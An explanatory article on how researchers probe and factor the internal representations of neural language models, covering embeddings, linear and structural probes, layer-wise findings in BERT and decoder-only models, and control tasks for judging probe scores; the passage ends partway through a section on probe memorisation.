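# Probing and component analysis of the representations learned by neural language models

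## What are the two ways of reading a learned representation?

Probing and component analysis are two families of methods for finding out what a neural network has encoded in the numbers it computes from text. The network turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, transforms the vectors step by step, and ends with an output such as the next word of a sentence or its translation into another language. The vector it computes for a word or sentence at some step is a representation. In probing, researchers train a much smaller program to predict a known property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the representations. In component analysis, they re-express the vectors along new axes and then try to work out what each axis stands for.

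Older language software needed neither method, because anyone could look up the information its statistical model used. Programs labelled each word with its part of speech, marked the grammatical links between words, and fed the results to the model. *Hidden in the Layers* (Mareček, Libovický and colleagues, 2020) describes how deep learning replaced those labels with numbers that the network learns during training, rather than ones designed by hand. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, researchers still use grammatical structure, but now mainly to study what happens inside language models and to answer questions in the cognitive and social sciences.

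### From words to vectors

A network cannot do arithmetic on spelling. It therefore starts from a fixed, numbered vocabulary and replaces the word at place *i* with a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at position *i* and a 0 everywhere else. It then multiplies this vector, *o*, by a matrix *E* that has one row for each word in the vocabulary:

x = oE

Since *o* is zero in all places but one, the multiplication picks out row *i*. That row is the word's static embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words and a few hundred numbers per row, *E* holds millions of numbers.

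The one-hot vector encodes only which word it is, so "cat" is as far from "cats" as it is from "parliament". Everything else in the embedding has to come from how words occur together in the training text. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s and which holds that words that appear in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

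Word2vec, a software package from 2013, turns the hypothesis into a procedure. It gives every word a random vector, then makes small adjustments to the vectors as it works through a large body of text. When it reaches the phrase "apricot jam", it moves the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" closer together and moves "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix". After enough text, the nearest neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy" and "juice".

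Word2vec stops at one vector per word. Larger networks pass the embeddings through a stack of layers, where a layer is a step that takes in the vectors from the step before and computes new ones. The simplest kind of layer has the form

h′ = A(hW + b)

where *h* is the incoming vector, *W* a matrix, *b* another vector and *A* a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. Training adjusts *E* and every *W* and *b* in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error on its task. In the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the layers also mix information between words through a mechanism called attention: the new vector for a word includes a weighted sum of vectors computed from other words in the text. Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 or more stacked blocks as the usual depth. In the original transformer of 2017 each representation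 had 512 numbers, and it kept that length from the bottom of the stack to the top.

The mixing produces contextual representations, each of which belongs to one occurrence of a word. In "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", the static embedding of "bank" is the same as it would be in a sentence about money, but the vectors in higher layers can include information from "pond". Sometimes the available context leaves a word's meaning ambiguous. "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" can continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide", and a model that reads from left to right computes its vector for "it" before processing either ending. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this vector might have aspects of both the chicken and the road.

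The common practice of treating the fifth vector in a layer as the representation of the fifth word assumes that the network keeps information about a word at that word's position. Mareček and colleagues point out that most training procedures do not force it to, but the evidence they collect mostly supports the assumption. For example, Ethayarajh's 2019 comparison of three contextual models found that vectors for the same word in different sentences are almost always more similar to one another than to vectors for other words. There are exceptions, such as a German-English translation system that typically attended to the position just after the word it was translating.

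A second complication is that current models work on tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, whereas most linguistic features, such as part of speech, number or tense, belong to whole words. Researchers often average the vectors of a word's fragments, so they study a vector that the network itself never uses.

### What the training tasks require

Three tasks with very different demands recur in this field. One is language modelling, the prediction of the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's example assigns a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", and almost nothing to "of". It is hard to limit what might help with this prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "keys" being plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes in between. Jurafsky and Martin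 list other blanks that require arithmetic (the square root of 4), literary history (the author of *A Room of One's Own*), or only a social stereotype ("he" after "The professor said that").

In neural machine translation, the classic design has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the target sentence. Grammar matters in this task. To translate "the man" into French, for example, a system must choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* based on the noun that follows, because English uses "the" for all four.

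Sentiment analysis is much narrower. The model predicts whether a text is positive or negative, and perhaps how strongly. Mareček and colleagues studied one that classified comments in a Czech film database. Such a model could probably do a decent job using little more than whether each word is positive or negative, without distinguishing nouns from verbs. It therefore makes sense to ask which features are important *for a task*, as well as which are present.

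In 2020, researchers mostly trained a separate network for each of these tasks. Developers now train a single large language model to follow written instructions, such as Jurafsky and Martin's examples of translating a sentence from English to Chinese and labelling the sentiment of a film comment. The model does both tasks by predicting the next word, which makes its representations harder to explain.

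### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

People can read some vectors without a special method. For example, each coordinate can be the number of times a word appears near another word in Wikipedia. The vector for "cherry" then has the values 442 for "pie", 8 for "data" and 2 for "computer". The psychologist Charles Osgood's work in the 1950s led to a shorter description, in which people rate a word on three scales: how pleasant it is, how intense it is, and how much control it suggests. On these scales, "heartbreak" is (2.5, 5.7, 3.6).

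Learned vectors have no such labels. Jurafsky and Martin print a 50-number example that begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095, and nothing about the first number ties it to plurals or to food. Mareček and colleagues explain that training starts from random values and that every coordinate of an embedding feeds into the same inputs of the next layer, so no coordinate starts with a special role.

A little algebra makes the point sharper. Suppose the next layer multiplies the embedding *x* by a matrix *W*. Take any invertible square matrix *R*, replace every embedding *x* by *xR*, and replace *W* by *R*⁻¹*W*. Then

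(xR)(R⁻¹W) = xW

and the network behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate of every embedding may have changed. Success at the task does not favour one version over the other. The random start has a large say in which version training reaches, and two trainings of the same model on the same data do in fact give different embeddings.

This argument holds exactly only for the simple case, because parts of some networks treat coordinates one at a time. Individual coordinates can also show patterns. When Pennington and colleagues plotted the vectors from GloVe, their set of word embeddings, as coloured columns, they saw horizontal bands where certain coordinates took similar values across a great many words, most clearly the frequent ones. They thought the bands were unlikely to have a linguistic origin. Mareček and colleagues also found bands in word2vec embeddings of Czech.

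The arrangement of the vectors relative to one another does carry meaning. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", so a difference in gender corresponds roughly to a direction in the space. Arrangements can even match across languages. Without using a dictionary, researchers have found a linear map between two sets of embeddings trained on separate texts in two languages, and the map was accurate enough to start off a translation system. A feature is therefore more likely to lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates, than in a single coordinate. But a space of several hundred dimensions has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them.

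### Starting from the feature, or from the vectors

In probing, researchers first choose a feature to look for, such as part of speech. They run a trained model over text in which people have labeled that feature, and record the model's representations, which are vectors. They then keep the model frozen and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. For "The cat meows for dinner", the probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, called this the most common way of connecting parts of a network with linguistic properties. The method is supervised because people supply the correct labels.

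Probing can only find features that someone has already decided to look for and has annotated data for. Mareček and colleagues argue that this leads to bias as well as missed discoveries. Features with large annotated datasets are the easiest to probe for, and each success then appears to confirm the linguistic theory that guided the annotation.

Musil (2021), in *Representations of Meaning in Neural Networks for NLP*, defines component analysis as an unsupervised method for factoring the space of embeddings into meaningful components. Unlike in probing, the researcher first uses a general criterion to find new axes and only then looks for a name that fits each one. Principal component analysis, independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders use different criteria. The general approach goes back at least to Jeffrey Elman, who around 1990 trained small networks to predict words in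 artificial sentences, grouped the words by their internal vectors, and found that the groups followed grammatical categories.

Researchers in Prague applied both methods to the same vectors. Musil trained a probe that successfully labeled the part of speech of Czech words from the embeddings in a translation encoder. Mareček and colleagues, including Musil, conclude little from that success, because a classifier can divide a space of so many dimensions along more or less arbitrary lines, and a line that separates nouns from verbs need not matter to the translation. They put more weight on principal component analysis, which orders its axes by how much the vectors vary along them. Along the first few axes, the words clustered by part of speech, although the procedure used no part-of-speech labels. However, a probe's accuracy gives researchers a number to compare across models, which a plot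 of clusters does not.

Musil finds unsupervised results more convincing because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. This is true of finding the axes, but not of naming them. The Czech plots show clusters of nouns and verbs because each point is coloured by part of speech, using the same sort of labels that a probe needs. Component analysis postpones the choice of feature, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

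Both methods examine what representations contain. Behavioural tests check only the model's output on specially constructed sentences, while circuit analysis traces the operations that turn representations into an output. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, treat the study of representations and the study of operations as separate undertakings that both complement explanations of behaviour.

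"Component analysis" has two meanings that can be confused. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), the components are parts of the network, namely neurons, which are single computing units, and attention heads, which carry out attention. Component analysis in that sense means working out what each part does. Mareček and colleagues, like Musil, use the term for factoring a vector space, and a principal component in their sense usually doesn't correspond to any single part of the network.

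Mareček and colleagues describe probing and component analysis as the two main techniques for interpreting word embeddings. They write that probing can show that embeddings represent various linguistic features, depending on the model's training task, and that component analysis can show which features are important for a given task. They add that the structure of the embedding space is not yet completely understood for complex tasks such as language modelling and translation.

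The later sections test each part of this claim. The first two parts each rely on an inference that could fail. A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the vectors, so a high score alone does not establish that the model represents the feature. High variance along an axis shows how the words are spread out, but concluding that the task depends on that axis requires further argument. The third part dates from 2020, before sparse autoencoders were widely used on large language models, and how far it still holds depends on what researchers have explained since.

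## How do probes work, and what have they found?

A probing experiment involves two models and two datasets. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, calls the model under study *f* and the probe *g*. Developers trained *f* on its original task, such as marking texts as positive or negative. The probe has a different task, such as naming the part of speech of each word, and its own annotated dataset.

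### One experiment, step by step

Suppose the feature is part of speech and *f* has twelve layers. The researchers freeze *f* and record the vector that layer *l* computes for each word in the annotated dataset. Belinkov writes this representation as *f_l(x)*, where *x* is the input. A shorter notation for a single word's vector is *h*.

Researchers pair each vector with its label, *z*, such as "verb" for "meows". They train the probe *g* on most of the pairs, then measure how often its predictions match the labels on the rest, which come from sentences not used in training. Repeating this for each of the twelve layers gives a curve of accuracy by layer, and most claims about which layer encodes what are based on such curves.

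The simplest common probe is linear:

g(h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix *A* has one row per label. Multiplying a row by *h* gives a score for that label, and *b* adds a constant to each score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the scores for "meows" are 3 for verb, 1 for noun and 0 for determiner, the results are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are .84, .11 and .04. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to raise the probability of the right label.

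A linear probe scores two labels equally along a flat boundary through the space, so it does well only if flat boundaries separate the labels. It is also small. For vectors of 1,024 numbers and the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed newspaper text, *A* and *b* contain 46,125 numbers in total.

A multilayer probe adds at least one step in between. Leaving out the constants, it has the form

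g(h) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The extra step lets the boundaries bend. For part of speech this can make almost no difference: Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, reports 97.3% accuracy for a multilayer probe and 97.2% for a linear one on the same vectors.

Researchers have defended both linear and more complex probes. Hupkes and colleagues warned in 2018 that a complex probe might infer features that the network doesn't use. The argument for complex probes is that a linear probe would miss a useful property if the network encoded it in a form that no flat boundary picks out.

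A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low. Researchers compare such a score with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, of a probe on static embeddings, or of a probe on a copy of the network whose weight matrices are still random. The random copy is a more demanding baseline than it sounds, because a probe can extract a good deal of information from its vectors too. Researchers later introduced controls with random labels and measures of description length to separate what the probe learned from what the vectors contained.

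### Early probes of words and sentences

Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, ran perhaps the first probing experiments in 2015, on static embeddings. Earlier researchers had judged embeddings by how well a larger system performed with them, which gave little information about what the vectors contained. Probing took a more stable form over the next three years, as several groups applied it to sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a single vector.

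Adi and colleagues (2017) tested, among other things, whether a probe could predict a sentence's length from its vector. Conneau and colleagues (2018) probed for properties including tense and the maximum depth of the sentence's parse tree. A network that represents sentences of any length with a fixed set of a few hundred or thousand numbers may well lose information, and probing for simple properties is a way to find out what is lost.

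These studies also shaped how people interpret probe results. Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense probe to mean that the encoder stored tense in readable form. Adi and colleagues took failure to mean that the property was not encoded, or at least not in a useful way. But failure is weak evidence of this, since a probe can also fail because it is too simple or has too few examples. Conneau and colleagues found that more complex probes scored higher but left the ranking of sentence encoders much the same, so their comparisons between encoders were more reliable than the scores.

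### The structural probe

Unlike tense and length, which are single labels, a parse tree connects all the words in a sentence. In 2019 Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed the structural probe to look for such trees in the vectors of two English models, ELMo and BERT. ELMo is a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. Neither model was trained on parse trees.

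In a dependency tree, every word except the root hangs from another word, its head. Take "The keys in drawers rust". The root is "rust", and its subject "keys" hangs from it. Both "the" and "drawers" hang from "keys", and "in" hangs from "drawers". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

| | the | keys | in | drawers | rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
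| **keys** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **in** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **drawers** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **rust** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the sentence, "drawers" is right beside "rust" and "keys" is three places away, but in the tree "keys" is closer to "rust" than "drawers" is. Closeness in the tree is the useful kind for grammar because the verb has to agree with "keys".

The probe is a matrix *B*, and Hewitt and Manning train it so that

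‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

for every pair of words *i* and *j*. The double bars denote the length of a vector and *d* is the distance in the tree. Training minimises the gap between the two sides, added up over all sentences *s*:

min over B of Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by its square stops long sentences, which have more word pairs, from dominating the sum. A single *B* has to work for every sentence, which is the demanding part.

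For one small tree it is easy to write down what a perfect *B* would produce. Put "rust" at the origin and give each link its own axis, so that following a link away from the root adds 1 on that axis:

- rust = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- keys = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- the = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- drawers = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- in = (1, 0, 1, 1)

The difference between "the" and "in" is (0, 1, −1, −1). Its squared length is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals the distance between the two words in the table. The other nine pairs also match the table.

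The same example shows why the length has to be squared. "The", "drawers" and "rust" are each one link from "keys" and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, two points that are 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from each other must lie directly opposite each other across "keys", and a third point can't be opposite both. With squared distances, the three words only need to lie in perpendicular directions from "keys", since 1² + 1² = 2. Hewitt credits this explanation to Reif and colleagues. It doesn't explain why squared distance also works better than the sum of the absolute differences along each axis, which can also reproduce tree distances exactly.

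Distances alone don't show which end of a link is the head. To identify the head, a second probe learns a matrix *B* for which the squared length of *Bh* matches the word's depth, or number of links from the root. In the example, the squared lengths of the same points also happen to match the depths: 0 for "rust", 1 for "keys", 2 for "the" and "drawers", and 3 for "in".

Researchers turn predicted distances into a tree by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Suppose a probe predicts 0.9 for the–keys, 1.0 for in–drawers, 1.1 for drawers–rust, 1.2 for keys–drawers, 1.4 for keys–rust, and more than 2 for everything else. The first four links connect all five words. Three are right and drawers–rust is wrong, so the score is 75%.

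Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank. The table gives the percentage of links that the distance probe placed correctly and the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe identified the root. The first four rows are baselines.

| Source of the tree or vectors | Correct links | Correct roots |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input layer, no context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
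| Input layer averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Input layer plus an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half of the links right, because many English words attach to the word beside them. The fairest comparison is with the untrained recurrent layer, which can mix information between words but has not learned how. BERT-large beats it by about 23 points, and that gap is better evidence of learned syntax than the 82.5% score alone.

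Hewitt and Manning also limited how many dimensions *B* could output. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, even though most of the models used vectors with 1,024, so the trees fit in a small part of the space. Chi and colleagues later found that a probe trained on one language could extract trees for other languages from multilingual BERT.

A deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly parse better than the structural probe, as Hewitt acknowledges. The structural probe tests a narrower claim, that the geometry of the whole representation space reflects distances in the parse tree, so a positive result is more informative.

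However, average scores don't show where the method fails. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two decoder-only models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. A decoder-only model computes each word's vector from that word and the ones before it. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probe did about as well as the raw vectors without *B*. The probe also failed on simple sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where the wrong noun is next to the verb, much like the drawers–rust error above. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

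Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested the Polar Probe, which learns the type and direction of each link as well as the distances. Its accuracy fell more slowly than the plain structural probe's as the words got farther apart, although both probes used the same vectors. The vectors must therefore have contained some of the information that the structural probe missed, so part of the drop in its accuracy came from the probe itself.

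### Do features appear in a fixed order across layers?

Tenney and colleagues put a wider range of features on a common footing in 2019 with a set of tasks called edge probing. The probe receives the vectors for one stretch of text, or for two, and has to name a label. It doesn't have to find the stretches itself. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, list the eight tasks. Three are syntactic: parts of speech, constituents (phrases such as "the old keys") and dependencies. The others concern meaning:

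- named entities, such as people and places
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- proto-roles, which are finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose
- coreference, or which expressions refer to the same thing
- relations between entities

This work became famous for finding that BERT's layers, from bottom to top, seemed to follow the stages of older language software, which labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and then dealt with roles and reference. A common summary puts surface detail in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

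Niu and colleagues challenged this in 2022. They agreed that BERT's internal organisation was related to linguistic generalisations but did not think it resembled the old pipeline. A systematic review of 160 studies, *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the wider literature gives the pipeline only patchy support. Most studies of BERT locate syntax in the middle layers, sometimes with help from the lower ones, and there is reasonable agreement that the lower layers mostly encode information about individual words. Studies disagree about where meaning in general is encoded, with some favouring the lower, middle or upper layers and others finding it spread throughout. The training task matters too. In mBART, which has a different training objective from BERT, one study found syntax most readable in the last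 two layers.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a second review, found the same tendency. It covered 337 articles on syntax, including 56 probing studies that reported where in the model their probes did best, which was most often in the middle layers. But most of these studies described syntax as *stronger* in those layers, not confined to them. Graichen and colleagues prefer a view in which representations change gradually and the stages overlap. This fits the evidence better than a pipeline does, since a probe can read a feature best in layer 7 and still read it well in layers 3 and 12.

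### What holds for decoder-only models

Almost all of this research is about BERT and its relatives, while most current large language models are decoder-only. Of the 160 studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, 122 examined BERT or a single-language version of it. Only 13 examined GPT-2, and none examined Llama. One reason is cost, and another is that outsiders can't inspect the internal vectors of closed models. The review's search ended in October 2024, and newer work has narrowed the gap for models whose weights anyone can download.

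The broadest of these studies is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025). It covers 25 models, including GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and six languages: English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Li and Subramani wanted to know whether a model groups "walked" with "walk", which is the same dictionary word, or with "jumped", which has the same ending. They trained one set of probes to name the dictionary word and another to name the inflection, such as plural or past tense, at every layer. Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which needs no step-by-step training because a formula gives the best weights directly:

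W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The rows of *X* are the recorded vectors, and the rows of *Y* are their one-hot labels. *I* is the identity matrix, and the constant *λ* keeps the weights small.

For English, the linear probes identified the inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. Accuracy on the dictionary word started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, though it fell less in the larger decoder-only models than in BERT. The other languages mostly showed the same pattern. The exception was Turkish, which builds long words out of many endings. Accuracy on its inflection was around 0.8 to 0.9, and accuracy on the dictionary word fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

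Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical form because it constrains what can come next, while they move away from the identity of the current word. This is plausible, but they also give a more mundane explanation. There are thousands of dictionary words and only a handful of inflections, so identifying the word is much harder than identifying its inflection. The finding about inflection holds under either explanation. Since tense and number are encoded throughout the model, asking where it encodes them seems a bit misguided.

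Results for more recent models vary more on a harder construction. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) probed seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families for this distinction, using 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. With two candidates per sentence, guessing would get about 24 right. The best probe got all 48 right for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 45 for a 0.6-billion-parameter version, but only 30 for a small Llama trained to follow instructions and 29 for the base version of Gemma 4.

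These scores are inflated because Lu and colleagues report the best result over all layers and five combinations of word positions. The best of that many attempts would exceed 24 by luck alone, so 29 is very weak evidence. The perfect score for the largest Qwen3 is much harder to dismiss, although 48 sentences is a small sample.

### Which features are easy to recover, and which are hard?

Higher probe accuracy for inflection than for trees doesn't show that a model "knows" inflection better. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond Decodability*. Their probes identified the speaker from a speech model's vectors with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in labels and difficulty, so the scores don't show which property shapes the vectors more.

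Shen and colleagues reverse the probe to answer that question. Their "encoding probe" predicts the vector from a list of features, then drops one group of features and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. This also helps with a second problem. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so an ordinary probe might recognise the word and infer its category from that alone. In the reversed test, grammatical features count only for what they add to word identity. Syntactic and lexical features each made a separate contribution, which suggests that syntax is more than a by-product of vocabulary.

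Even so, some patterns are consistent enough to rely on. Probes recover part of speech and common inflections very well in both old and new models. They also recover a good part of the parse tree, especially the short links near the top. Rare forms are harder, and Li and Subramani's probes did worst on comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms. López-Otal and colleagues report weak or inconclusive evidence for agreement with infrequent verbs and for reflexives such as "herself", and contradictory results on negation. Their overall verdict is favourable on syntax and somewhat weaker on meaning, although probes do well with, for example, words that have several senses. They found too few studies of morphology as a whole to make a general claim, so the evidence on inflection across 25 models fills a gap. Discourse is almost unexplored, with 6 studies compared with 113 on syntax.

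Probing succeeds so often that it is not much use for telling a model's strengths from its weaknesses. Of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues checked, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Journals and conferences favour positive results, which may partly explain the high rate. The stronger evidence is that the success rate hardly varied from one type of syntax to another, even though tests of models' output show clear differences. Models do well on agreement and less well on constructions in which syntax interacts with meaning. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), probing accuracy also failed to predict performance on targeted grammar tests across 32 models.

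### A probe needs a feature that someone has already named

Probing requires features that people have already chosen and annotated, and a better classifier would not change this. Belinkov points out that existing datasets are often limited to English and to certain properties, and that researchers have to focus on properties they already expect to matter for the model's task.

The long list of properties that probes have found partly reflects what linguists and engineers had already annotated. Among the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% tested only English. Most of the articles dealt with parts of speech, agreement, word order and tree structure, which are relatively easy to study with existing language software. Ellipsis, negation and the binding of pronouns got far less attention.

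Annotation schemes also involve choices that a probe can't test. In the tree above, "in" hangs from "drawers". A linguist could just as well treat the preposition as the head of its phrase, and hang "in" from "keys" and "drawers" from "in". This would change only six of the ten distances, each by one link, so vectors that fit one tree reasonably well will also fit the other reasonably well. A high score would then support whichever scheme the researcher used, but provide little evidence about which of them, if either, is closer to what the model computes.

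Hewitt was aware of this, which is one reason the structural probe predicts distances between words instead of heads. If the model's vectors represent a preposition's place in the tree differently from the annotation, the probe can still recover most of the tree. This makes it less sensitive to details, but its target is still a tree drawn by annotators.

The opposite error is harder to notice, because if a model sorts words into a category that has no name in linguistics, researchers can't tell from the probing results that they have missed it. In 2020, Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to get around this with a probe that could form its own subgroups while learning to predict a broader property. Some of the groups matched known distinctions, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Others were categories that standard datasets don't usually mark, and the probe also split the main semantic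 roles into many finer types. But the researchers still had to choose the broader property, and Belinkov called the work an isolated effort.

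## When does a high probe score mean that the model learned the feature?

A probe can often name a word's part of speech just by recognising the word, so even a score of 97% may come more from the probe's labelled examples than from what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, including tasks unrelated to what the model learned.

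### What to compare a score with

The weakest of the usual baselines always guesses the most common label. A stronger one gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) scored 89.9% this way on the Penn Treebank, without any network. Probes on static embeddings also scored about 90%. With all the labelled data, trained and random embeddings did about equally well, because the probe only had to tell the words apart. A score of 90% on contextual representations would therefore show nothing about context.

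To find out how much of the rest comes from training, Zhang and Bowman probed a recurrent network with the same architecture as their trained ones but with random weights. They also varied how many labelled sentences they trained the probe on. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for the untrained network's first layer and for the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

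| Labelled sentences | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, training the network seems to add only three points. With 1% of the data, the trained network leads the untrained one by twenty points, and the untrained network does worse than the simple word-by-word guess.

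Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector. The probes were more accurate on the untrained network's vectors than on those of any trained network, so better-preserved neighbours can't explain why the language model scored higher than the untrained network on part-of-speech tagging.

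### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels instead of the network. Their control task for part of speech gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. For example, "keys" might be labelled a determiner in every sentence and "rust" a preposition. The model's training could not have produced these assignments, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

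A second control task is for dependency trees, where the real task is to identify each word's head. The control task instead assigns each word one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "drawers" gets the first-word rule, its head in "The keys in drawers rust" is "The".

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results are for the first contextual layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe, which is the counterpart for word pairs of a linear probe, scores each possible head *j* of word *i* as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, with a single matrix *A*.

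| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the multilayer probe beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real labels and by more than twenty points on the random ones, so its tiny advantage on the real labels is poor evidence that ELMo encodes anything the linear probe missed. The linear probe also memorised enough to get 71% of random tags right. In predicting syntactic heads, the multilayer probe scored slightly higher on the arbitrary rules than on the real trees. But it also beat the bilinear probe by more than three points on the real trees, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer it for this task because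 some information about the trees may not be available to a bilinear function.

Most of this capacity was unnecessary. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help. At a typical setting, selectivity was 4.1.

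Selectivity also reversed a ranking of layers. Several studies had found part of speech easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was likewise more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity also changed the comparison with an untrained network. A multilayer probe scored 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the untrained network, which would suggest that training made no difference, but its selectivity was 8.8 on ELMo and 1.6 on the untrained network.

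Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's score on random tags, which was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The second layer was more selective only because this score was lower. Words are harder to recognise there, so the probe's success probably depends less on recognising them, but this doesn't mean that the second layer encodes part of speech better. The reversal didn't occur with every probe either. On heads, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

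In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the design of the control task. It gives each word one fixed label, whereas in English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They question why anyone should want that, since learning a language involves a lot of memorising. Belinkov raises the more practical problem that random word labels suit features of words, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a feature of a whole sentence.

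### How much do probes memorise in practice?

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no other way to predict the labels, but with real labels the probe might not need to memorise. In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020) measured how much probes memorise when they are trained on real labels.

Contextual representations require whole sentences, so training and test data inevitably share words. With static embeddings, researchers can avoid this overlap by setting aside half the vocabulary for testing. Testing contextual representations only on words that never occurred in training doesn't solve the problem, because such words are mostly rare and may be harder for other reasons.

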